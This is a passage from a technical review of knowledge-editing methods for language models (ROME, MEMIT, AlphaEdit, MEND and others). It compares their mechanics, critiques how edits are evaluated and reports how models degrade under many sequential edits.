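and the outputs for the protected keys stay as they were. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so a developer computes it once and reuses it for every edit.

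Suppose that AlphaEdit protects the common key (1, 0) in the worked example. Then P = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which keeps only the second entry of a key, and Pk = (0, 1). Without any further penalty on the size of the change, the edit is

r(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk) = [[0, −1], [0, 1]]

The key (1, 1) still produces (0, 2), and the output for (1, 0) no longer changes. But the output for (0, 1) now changes by (−1, 1), more than with ROME, because the whole edit must act through the unprotected entry.

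The problem grows when the new key lies mostly in protected directions. For k = (1, 0.1) and the same gap r, the unprotected entry is only 0.1, so the second column of the change must be ten times r. The published version of AlphaEdit avoids such large changes by penalizing their size, but this weakens the edit. With the penalty, the edit covers half the distance to its target for k = (1, 1) but only 1% for k = (1, 0.1).

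Real keys also rarely leave any direction completely unused. To find room for edits, Fang and colleagues measure how strongly the protected keys use each direction and treat values below 0.01 as zero. Edits in these directions therefore still change the protected outputs slightly. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that K₀ is only a finite sample of what the model knows, and cites BetaEdit, a later method, for measurements of how this leakage builds up over successive edits.

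The proof that AlphaEdit leaves protected knowledge unchanged therefore gives little assurance about facts outside the sample. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments by making 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The model gave the new answers as often as Fang and colleagues had reported, but its score on neighbouring facts, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89% to 69%. MEMIT scored lower, at 52%, in Fang and colleagues' tests. On newer model families, Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven. They think this is because the method assumes an internal layout that some of these models don't share. Phi-3, for example, fuses MLP matrices that are separate in Llama.

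### Fine-tuning and trained editors

A developer could also train the model a little more on "The Space Needle is located in Paris". Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that the model then tends to overfit, learning that one sentence but failing on rephrasings and changing its answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in the original training data protects the unrelated answers better, but in their experiments the new fact still didn't carry over well to other wordings. Few developers also keep the full training data at hand.

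The worked example shows one reason for the side effects. For a single key, gradient descent changes W by a column times the row kᵀ, without the C⁻¹ that would reduce the effect on common keys. If it is used only to move the output for (1, 1) to (0, 2), the total change to W is [[−0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], which moves the common key's output two and a half times as far as ROME does. This is only a rough picture of real fine-tuning, which acts on several tokens at once.

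MEND, the method that Mitchell and colleagues propose, trains a second network to improve these gradients. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is always a column δ times a row uᵀ, where u is the input to the matrix. MEND's network takes u and δ and returns adjusted versions, ũ and δ̃. The edit is then

W becomes W − αδ̃ũᵀ

with a learned step size α. Working with two vectors instead of the full matrix keeps the second network small enough to train on one graphics processor in under a day, even for models with more than 10 billion weights.

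During training, MEND makes a practice edit, such as changing the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to Boris Johnson. It then computes a loss with two parts:

loss = c × (−log p(new answer | rephrased question)) + KL(before, after)

The first part of MEND's training loss rewards the edited model for answering "Who is the UK PM?" correctly. The second measures how much the edit changes its predictions on a random unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for. Once trained, MEND makes an edit in about a tenth of a second.

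Meng and colleagues compared these methods on single edits to GPT-2 XL, using CounterFact, a dataset they built from deliberately false statements. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The last column shows how often it still preferred the old answer for similar subjects, where that answer is correct.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
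|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After MEND changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. MEND's training probably explains much of this. It penalises changes in the model's output on random questions, which seldom concern similar subjects, so the editor gets little training in leaving such subjects unchanged.

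ROME's developers made this comparison on a dataset they designed to expose this fault. On zsRE, an older set of ordinary questions, a version of MEND trained on similar questions handled rephrasings better than ROME did. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained editors can be sensitive to changes of subject area and to accumulating edits. Researchers still use MEND for comparison, as in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026). Other methods store edits outside the weights.

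### What happens inside an edited model

ROME changes an MLP layer in the middle of the network, but the answer comes out at the end. In between, as Cao and colleagues found, attention in the middle and later layers does most to promote the new answer. They measured each layer's contribution by how much its output c raises the log probability of an answer y when the model adds it to the residual stream h at the last position:

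contribution = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They computed this before and after about 50 successful and 50 failed edits with each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, and a method that only adds the new fact and some worked examples to the prompt. In successful edits, MLP layers supported the new answer modestly in Llama 2 7B and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL.

The large role of attention in ROME and MEMIT is partly expected, because both methods write the new value at the subject's last token and attention has to carry it to the end of the prompt. But attention also played a large role in steering. When Cao and colleagues steered only the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer in 98% of 120 cases, compared with 3% when they steered only the MLP outputs of those layers.

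The four methods produced broadly similar patterns, even though one of them changes no weights. A shift towards the new answer in these attention layers therefore isn't enough to tell whether the new fact came from an edit or from the prompt. The results cover single edits in two older models.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether the old fact remains in the model after an edit. They trained a single mask on 3,000 different edits to make the model prefer its original answers again. The mask is a pattern of ones and zeros that removes some weights of the edited matrix. They then applied it to 1,700 other edits.

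In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the matrix reversed 82% of the ROME edits it was not trained on, and in 77% of cases the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit. For MEMIT, a mask on one edited layer reversed 74%. The figures for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B were between 68% and 79%. One fixed mask can hardly contain the original answers for hundreds of unseen subjects, so the edited model must still contain them. This fits earlier evidence that several layers can supply the same fact.

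Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to their strength. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and gave the new answers 0.87 after ROME. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, later attention layers respond to it too strongly, and the original fact no longer reaches the output. The mask works mainly by removing this excess attention. When the researchers applied it before editing, the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need this mechanism, although more than a third still succeeded without the masked weights.

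A suppressed old answer may do no harm if a developer only wants the model to give a new president's name. But it is a serious problem if the developer has promised to delete a fact, because anyone with access to the weights might recover it. Holmov and colleagues suggest that suppression may also explain why ROME and MEMIT often fail to change related facts. Other methods may affect more of the model's reasoning. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses its own method to edit the first step of two-step questions and tracks the new intermediate answer with the logit lens. At the final layer, the edit raised that answer's median rank from 1,072nd to 34th.

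### Why an edit cannot select a source

An edit request consists of a subject, a relation and a new answer, such as the Space Needle, its location and Paris. ROME combines these with a prompt, the model's weights and C. The formula doesn't take a document, publisher, date or reason as input, so the same new fact produces the same edit whether it came from a newspaper or a government agency, or the developer made it up. ROME works on nearly all of CounterFact, where every new answer is false.

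The old weights don't supply the missing information, because the formula uses them only through Wk, the layer's current output for the subject, which already combines everything training stored there. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of text because they have no access to the keys and values from training ("pretraining is opaque"). The sample usually comes from Wikipedia. The method uses it only to estimate which keys are common, so it doesn't make the model trust Wikipedia. AlphaEdit likewise preserves the model's current output for its protected keys, whichever source the model learned that output from.

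When sources disagree, the developer has to choose between them before editing, because a valid list of edits in MEMIT cannot contain two different answers for the same subject and relation. If one agency puts a city's population at 2 million and another at 3 million, the developer enters one figure, and the weights keep no record of the disagreement.

An edited model can also generate claims that have no source. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim was not part of the edit and appears to be a guess that fits his new profession. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible new facts with "no basis in evidence".

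Removing a publisher's influence by editing would require a list of every answer that depends on the publisher and what the model would have answered otherwise. Model editing provides neither. For example, xAI could in principle edit Grok's answer about which side has committed more political violence. But the edit would not stop Grok from drawing on Media Matters or Rolling Stone for other answers, and it would override the original answer even where government data supported it.

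A developer can log which document justified each edit, and can undo a single edit exactly by subtracting its change Δ from the weights W. But the log doesn't cover what the model learned in training.

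## Testing whether an edit changed the fact

After ROME edits GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris, the model almost always completes the prompt used for the edit with "Paris". This is weak evidence that the fact has changed, because ROME searches for a change that produces this completion. Researchers therefore ask the edited model other questions, and their results depend heavily on how they score the answers.

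### The four usual measures

| Measure | What the edited model should do | Example question and correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Give the new answer to the edited question | "Where is the Space Needle?" (Paris) |
| Generalisation | Give the new answer when the wording changes | "Which city has the Space Needle?" (Paris) |
| Locality | Keep its answers to unrelated questions | "Where is Pike Place Market?" (Seattle) |
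| Portability | Use the new fact to answer questions that depend on it | "Which river runs through the Space Needle's city?" (the Seine) |

Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and locality "specificity". Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey, define efficacy as

efficacy = average over edits of 1[answer to the edited question = new answer]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Generalisation uses the same formula with rephrased questions, and locality compares the model's answers before and after the edit.

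Datasets differ in how they score an edit. CounterFact only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. zsRE checks the answer token by token, and other datasets search the model's text for the expected words. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compares these scoring methods on four editors, making 16 edits at a time to GPT-J. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first when scored by probability (86.6%) and last when scored by tokens (31.2%).

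Searching the text can also credit wrong answers. In one example, the model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with "Rome". It wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament, then gave Rome as his birthplace, and the program counted this as correct.

### Supplying the correct preceding words

Many tests use teacher forcing, which means that the model never writes its own answer. At each position, the program supplies the question and the correct answer up to that point, then checks only the next token:

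score = average over t of 1[most likely token after (question, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) = y_t]

Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that each word is one token. If the edited model still starts its answer with "Illinois", the program marks that token wrong but gives the model "Massachusetts" to continue from. The model then easily predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology". It scores 75%, although it would have named the old employer if it had written the whole answer on its own.

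Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured this effect on Llama 3 8B before any edit. The model's own answers agreed with the dataset on only about 33% of 2,000 locality questions from zsRE. On the rest, it still matched 37.6% of the dataset's tokens under teacher forcing. A stricter score, which requires every token to match, understates agreement. The model scored 0.5% even on questions where it agreed with the dataset, because it worded its answers differently.

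They recommend dropping the answer key from locality tests and measuring how far the edit changes the model's predictions. One simple version compares the probabilities of the next token p at the end of an unrelated question:

KL = sum over tokens of p_before × log(p_before / p_after)

This is 0 if the edit changes nothing, and no answer words can influence it.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much the usual scoring inflates efficacy. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question sets. When a model got a question wrong, they edited in the correct answer, one edit at a time. The usual scoring gave an average of about 96% across six methods and three models. They then added a task instruction, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had another language model judge the answer. On Llama 2 7B, the average was 38.5%, with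 ROME at 58.5% and GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, at 1.2%.

They also changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. For fine-tuning, they used a variant called FT-M.

| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From correct preceding words to the model's own | 98.5% → 96.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% | 100% → 100% |
| The same change, with a task instruction | 93.0% → 85.1% | 90.7% → 78.6% | 93.7% → 80.0% |
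| From cutting the answer at the correct length to letting the model stop | 95.4% → 47.8% | 88.6% → 46.1% | 100% → 20.2% |
| The same change, with a task instruction | 78.3% → 55.6% | 70.4% → 52.9% | 75.1% → 52.8% |

Teacher forcing hides some errors, but cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer hides far more. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another gave the intended answer about April Fools' Day, "April 1st", but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". Neither output would be acceptable in a chatbot, but the repeated name doesn't contradict the edited fact. The 38.5% is therefore a better estimate of how often an edited model gives a usable answer than of how often the edit changed the fact.

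### Negated prompts

The four usual measures rarely check whether a model also gives the new answer where that answer would be wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed tests for this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They applied nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits on each of four datasets, in batches of 100, and adapted the older methods to protect facts from earlier batches.

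One edit changes the model's answer for the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The researchers gave the edited model two prompts, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same words followed by "not". After "not", the model shouldn't say "English". They also edited the model to say "English" after "is not" and tested it on the prompt without "not". The table gives the share of prompts for which Llama output the new answer word for word after MEMIT edits. MCF and WCF are two collections of counterfactual edits.

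| Dataset | Normal edit, normal prompt | Normal edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCF | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| WCF | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

On WCF, the nine methods that Liu and colleagues tested gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated prompts after normal edits to Llama. This contradicts their claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. They also describe the error rates on WCF as usually higher than on the other datasets, but their table shows the opposite.

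WCF isn't a clear success either. After negated edits, Llama gave the new answer to between 34% and 56% of the normal prompts. The results also depend on the scoring, since MEMIT's 6.2% on the negated WCF prompts rises to 80.3% if the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. After "is not", the edited model usually outputs something else, but it still wrongly ranks the new answer above the old one.

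A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't report how the unedited models complete the negated prompts. If unedited Llama often continues "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it was already ignoring the negation. MEMIT's 69.4% would be only slightly worse if the unedited model gave the original answer to 60% of the negated MCF prompts, but if it did so for only 5%, the edit would have caused most of the errors.

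This comparison is useful because MEMIT inserts its new value at the subject's name, before the model processes "not", so any difference between the two prompts must arise later. The results show that edited models often ignore negation, but they don't show that editing caused it. They may also reflect damage that built up over the 2,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues explain the failures by comparing editing to adversarial attacks, such as a tiny change to a photo of a panda that makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and its objective doesn't train the model to recognize when not to produce it. The model may learn to associate "Darrieux" with "English" without learning how the two are related.

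Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for this in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, because they made single edits and also tested the unedited models. One edit changes Spike Hughes's origins from London to Philadelphia. The prompt "The profession of Spike Hughes is" should still lead to "musician". On prompts like this, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the edit's new answer (here, "Philadelphia") above the correct one in 72.9% of cases after MEMIT edits and 57.4% after ROME edits, compared with 2.2% before editing. So the edit does tie the subject's name to the new answer, even when the question is about something else.

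Some of this problem may be avoidable. Ye and colleagues reduced the learning rate in MEMIT's search for a new value from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed the search more steps. This version did better on all their measures of the problem than MEMIT-LTI, a method other researchers had designed to solve it.

### True-or-false questions

Liu and colleagues also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. After MEMIT edits on the MCF dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of normal prompts but classified only 37.3% of the statements as true. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%.

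Qwen's score is low partly because the researchers left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. Suppose a model accepts 20 of 100 statements before editing, and afterward accepts those 20 plus 30 of the other 80. It now accepts half of all the statements, but its score is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. The measure is close to the share of denials that the edits reversed, so comparing it with the 50% expected from coin flips would be misleading.

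Another weakness is that the correct answer to every question is "true", so a damaged model that called everything true would score 100%. On the MQuAKE dataset, an editor called EMMET scored 74.1% on Qwen, while the other methods scored between 12% and 17%. Only 38.2% of EMMET's edits produced the new answer, so its high score could come from a bias towards "true", but checking this would require false statements as well.

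### Tests of consequences

An edit can also leave the model with facts that contradict each other. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of about 5,000 edits called RippleEdits to test for this. In one, the singer Prince gains a brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then:

- name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe
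- include Nicholas's profession when listing the professions of Prince's siblings
- name Nicholas as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson"
- still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister
- still give the same name for Prince's mother

Editing methods that changed the weights often inserted the new fact but failed to update the facts that follow from it. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, though these also left much room for improvement.

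A single average over such tests can be misleading, because a model can pass some of them without being edited. When Pohl and colleagues ran RippleEdits on GPT-J and searched the text for the expected answers, the unedited model scored 54.3%, higher than with any of the four editors.

MQuAKE tests longer chains of facts. If an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, the model should also give a new answer to "Who is the spouse of the British prime minister?" The questions need two, three or four steps, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance falls as the number of steps grows. On these questions, Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT raised GPT-J's score from 5.0% to 15.3% when they searched the model's text for the answer, but only from 20.4% to 21.1% under teacher forcing.

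A wrong answer to a chain question may have nothing to do with the edit. If the model couldn't name Starmer's wife before the edit, even a perfect edit wouldn't help, so a fair test first checks that the model can correctly give the other facts in the chain.

### What else should change?

To test the consequences of an edit, someone has to know what should follow from it. Philosophers have studied this problem for decades under the name belief revision, which asks how a rational person should change their other beliefs after learning something new. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems for model editing, some inherited from belief revision and others new.

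An edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots doesn't determine whether they are both American, both Canadian or both from a third country. Even a realistic update can be this vague. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places.

The Space Needle edit raises the same difficulty. Seattle built the tower for its 1962 World's Fair. If the tower is in Paris, the fair may have taken place there, or someone may have moved the tower later. A test that accepts only one of these answers partly measures whether the model guessed which one the test's designer had in mind.

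Other consequences are a matter of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely it seems to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues also point out that a model can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing that it is 80% sure. An edit may change one and not the other.

Another objection is that edit requests don't include their source. A developer may want the model to accept every correction from the company and resist false claims from users, but the request gives the model no way to tell these apart.

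To get a clear standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they knew how facts depended on each other. For example, people who had studied at a certain school of architecture were likely to be architects. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit, and the edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from these. This test avoids arguments about the right answer, but its setting is much simpler than that of a chatbot trained on the web.

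### Replies to the critics

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues argued that much of the reported failure comes from how researchers edit and test. An edit specifies one sentence, and many models would reproduce that sentence but give different answers about what follows from it. Which of these models a developer gets depends on details of the method. The usual tests also make the model complete a long phrase in one go, while chatbots are trained to work through questions in conversation.

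The researchers therefore put chain questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages. Another language model scored how well each answer used the new fact, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after ROME edits, compared with 6.4 before editing. About 57% of the answers got the top score and 24% got zero, so the model mostly either used the new fact fully or didn't use it at all. On a sample of 100 answers, human ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.88.

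In one example, a MEMIT edit made a model place the German railway station Wanne-Eickel in Switzerland. When asked about the official languages of the station's country, the model correctly listed German, French, Italian and Romansh. It also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which was not part of the edit.

This is good evidence that older tests underestimated what edited models can do. It doesn't answer the objection about shortcuts, because the same Qwen model ranked the new answer above the correct one on 67% of prompts about other properties of the subject. The study also tested only single edits and included no negated prompts or true-or-false questions.

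*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. For each new fact, such as Robert Sterling becoming head of McDonald's, Google's Gemini 3 writes a short background story. The model being edited then writes questions that combine the new fact with one it has already learned, such as what slogan Sterling's company uses. A copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt. A small set of weights added to the edited model is then trained so that it gives the same answers, usually without the story in its prompt.

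The researchers tested this training on Qwen3-32B with counterfactual edits from MQuAKE, letting the model reason step by step. The trained model correctly answered 83.0% of the questions that depended on the new facts, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit. The same training with direct questions about each fact reached 60.8%, so practice in combining facts helped substantially.

When the model reasoned before answering, efficacy on a set of realistic updates, such as new company heads, fell from 90.3% to 5.3% for ROME, from 91.2% to 9.6% for MEMIT, and from 96.5% to 17.5% for AlphaEdit. These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that ROME edits often survive in conversation. Gao and colleagues edited many facts together and used a larger model that reasons at length, but neither study isolates the reason for the difference.

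Implausible edits were harder to keep than realistic ones. When Gao and colleagues trained only on final answers, the model's score on questions that depended on counterfactual edits fell from 89.0% without reasoning to 43.6% with it. In one case, the model recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional and went back to what it had learned before the edit. Training on final answers was enough for realistic updates, where the model scored 94.4%. Datasets of false facts therefore partly test whether a model will accept implausible claims.

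The method needs more training than a ROME edit, and Gao and colleagues sometimes saw the model apply a new fact where it didn't belong. A story can give the model some of the context that Hase and colleagues found missing from edits, but Gemini made up the stories in these experiments, so they don't give the model a reliable record of where a fact came from.

### A short test list

Anyone judging an edit can ask for the following evidence:

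1. Results for the unedited model on every test, including the negated prompts.
2. Full answers that the model wrote by itself, in the format that users will see, with a person reading a sample.
3. Several wordings of the edited question, both with and without step-by-step reasoning.
4. Other questions about the same subject and questions about similar subjects, with the answers from before and after the edit side by side.
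5. Equal numbers of true and false statements about the edited fact.
6. Questions that depend on the new fact, limited to those with one defensible answer and to chains whose other facts the model already knows.
7. Indirect attempts to get the old answer, if the developer has promised to remove it.
8. The same tests again after the developer has made all the planned edits.

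## Making many edits to the same model

Correcting everything that one publisher got wrong could take thousands of edits. Suppose a news site has published ten articles a day for five years, or about 18,000 in all. If one article in ten reports an event that the model should describe differently, and each event takes two edits, a developer needs about 3,650 edits. Two per event may be too few. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to break events into edits. Their instructions include an example sentence in which Paul Wight founds a company in Bergen and appoints Martin Allen as its chief executive. The sentence becomes two edits, neither of which mentions Bergen.

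MEMIT lets a developer make all these edits in one batch. But people discover errors over time, so researchers who study long series of edits usually make them one after another, which damages the model more.

### How edits interfere with one another

An edit to one subject also slightly moves the layer's output for other subjects. Suppose each later edit moves the output for the Space Needle's key by 2% of the length of an average edit. If these movements point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. It reaches 20% of an average edit after 100 edits and 100% after 2,500. If they all point the same way, the total reaches 100% after only 50 edits.

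In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME to make up to 1,000 CounterFact edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They regularly tested whether the model still remembered earlier edits and how well it did on four general language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model gradually forgot earlier ones and got worse at the general tasks. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made it forget almost everything and fail all four tasks.

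The edited layer's distance from its original weights also rose slowly and then jumped. Gupta and colleagues explain that training fits a network's layers to one another, so when one layer changes too much, the others can no longer use its output.

However, the sudden collapse under ROME came from single edits rather than accumulation. Each of these edits immediately disabled a fresh model. On average, they moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. With MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits, but the edit that triggered the collapse was harmless when made first. Only about a third as many earlier edits were lost with MEMIT as with ROME, perhaps because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers.

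### Results by method and number of edits

Ren and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models and with more methods. They let each edited model write its own answers, and another language model judged them. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the edited answer to questions from zsRE. WISE keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights and selects either the copy or the original weights for each question.

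| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

WISE looks stable only because it hardly changed anything. The unedited model already scored 2.7%. AlphaEdit lasted longest, but after the full dataset of edits, the model's accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen from 14.3% to 8.4%. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, AlphaEdit scored about zero after a long series of edits, with every setting the researchers tried.

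To test general ability, they edited a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step, and gave it five sets of competition mathematics problems. The model averaged 53.5% before editing. ROME lowered this to 50.7% after 10 edits and to zero after 100. MEND lowered it to zero within 10 edits. With AlphaEdit, the model averaged 53.9% after 10 edits and 53.1% after 100, so the paper's claim that weight editing "consistently" damages core abilities is too strong. However, AlphaEdit lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 28.8% to 24.8% after 100 edits.

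Edits about events, which are closer to what correcting a news publisher would involve, did worse than edits about single facts. After a long series of event edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 14% of questions about the new events, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 57% to 20%.

### Change relative to the original signal

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the damage. They record a layer's activations on n = 100,000 texts and use a standard method, singular value decomposition, to find directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. The singular value σ of a direction measures this variation, and the typical size of the activations along that direction is σ/√n. If an edit moves an activation by c along the direction, its relative change is

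R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n |c| / σ

An R of 1 means that the edit moved the activation by as much as its typical size in that direction.

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about 4,922 and the smallest is about 0.0000385. The square root of 100,000 is about 316. If an edit moves an activation by 0.001 along each of these two directions, then

strongest direction: R = 316 × 0.001 / 4,922 ≈ 0.00006

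weakest direction: R = 316 × 0.001 / 0.0000385 ≈ 8,200

A movement that is negligible in one direction is enormous in the other. If T equal edits all push the same way, R also becomes T times as large. Ren and colleagues argue that edits therefore distort the weak directions first, and that later layers may spread the distortion.

Because R divides by σ, almost any change looks large where the original signal is tiny. The researchers acknowledge this, writing that R measures "relative fragility, not semantic importance" and that a large R does not by itself mean that the model will fail. The model may still work without a direction it barely uses.

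The reported averages also depend heavily on extreme cases. At layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, R averaged 339 after one ROME edit, but its largest value, in a single direction, was about 1.38 million. That direction accounted for nearly all of the average, and the other 4,095 averaged less than 4. A signal that weak may be little more than rounding error.

### Does relative change explain lost abilities?

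If a large R caused the damage, methods that produce it widely should harm a model sooner than methods that don't. After a single edit to Llama 3.1 8B, R was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions at every layer reported for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Yet all three edited models still worked, and they went on to collapse at very different times or not at all. For MEND, R was above 1 in fewer than 0.4% of directions, and MEND destroyed the model within 10 edits. (In the DeepSeek model, one of MEND's three layers did change as widely as ROME's.)

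At layer 30, the average size of the change was 9.00 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with the same spread. These methods change the weights differently, so something other than the edits may have contributed to these measurements.

The researchers' main evidence that R matters is a correlation between the typical R and how well the edits worked as the number of edits grew. For ROME, a higher R went with fewer successful edits (a rank correlation of −0.86) and worse answers to unrelated questions (−0.91). For MEMIT, the figures were −0.96 and −0.73. For AlphaEdit, they found no significant correlation. But R and the damage both grow with the number of edits, so anything else that grows with it, such as the total change in the weights, could produce similar correlations. The analysis also used scores on editing tests, not on mathematics.

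Other measurements in the same paper fit the loss of mathematical ability better. Ren and colleagues measured how closely the strongest directions in layer 30 of the DeepSeek model still aligned with the original ones after editing, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (fully aligned).

| Edits to the DeepSeek model | Mathematics average | Alignment of the top 10 directions | Alignment of the top 2,000 directions |
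|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 10 | 53.9% | 0.999 | 0.016 |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | 53.1% | 0.994 | 0.105 |
| ROME, 10 | 50.7% | 0.936 | 0.002 |
| ROME, 100 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Ten AlphaEdit edits were enough to disrupt the larger group, which includes many weaker directions, without reducing the model's mathematical ability. The model lost that ability only when the ten strongest directions had changed too. This suggests that disturbing the weak directions is often harmless and that damage to the strong ones matters more. Four edited models and one layer are too few to settle the question, and the change in the strong directions and the loss of ability could have a common cause.

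To test this directly, researchers could disturb only the weak directions, by the same relative amount that ROME does, and then give the model the mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues don't report such a test. They call their theory a "falsifiable hypothesis". So far, it explains why edits can affect much more than their target better than it explains which edits ruin a model.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

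Most editing datasets contain invented facts and at most a few tens of thousands of edits. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one, WikiBigEdit, from real changes. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and collected the facts that were added or changed between February and July 2024. They used GPT-3.5 to turn these facts into 506,035 question-answer pairs, about 3,350 for each day. The five models they tested, with 7 or 8 billion weights each, failed on 82% of the questions before any update.

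Some of these facts are old. One question, for example, asks for the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám, who died in the 12th century. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can learn obscure facts as well as replace outdated ones.

ROME, its revised version R-ROME, and MEMIT all collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE avoided collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to where it was before editing. The study did not include AlphaEdit.

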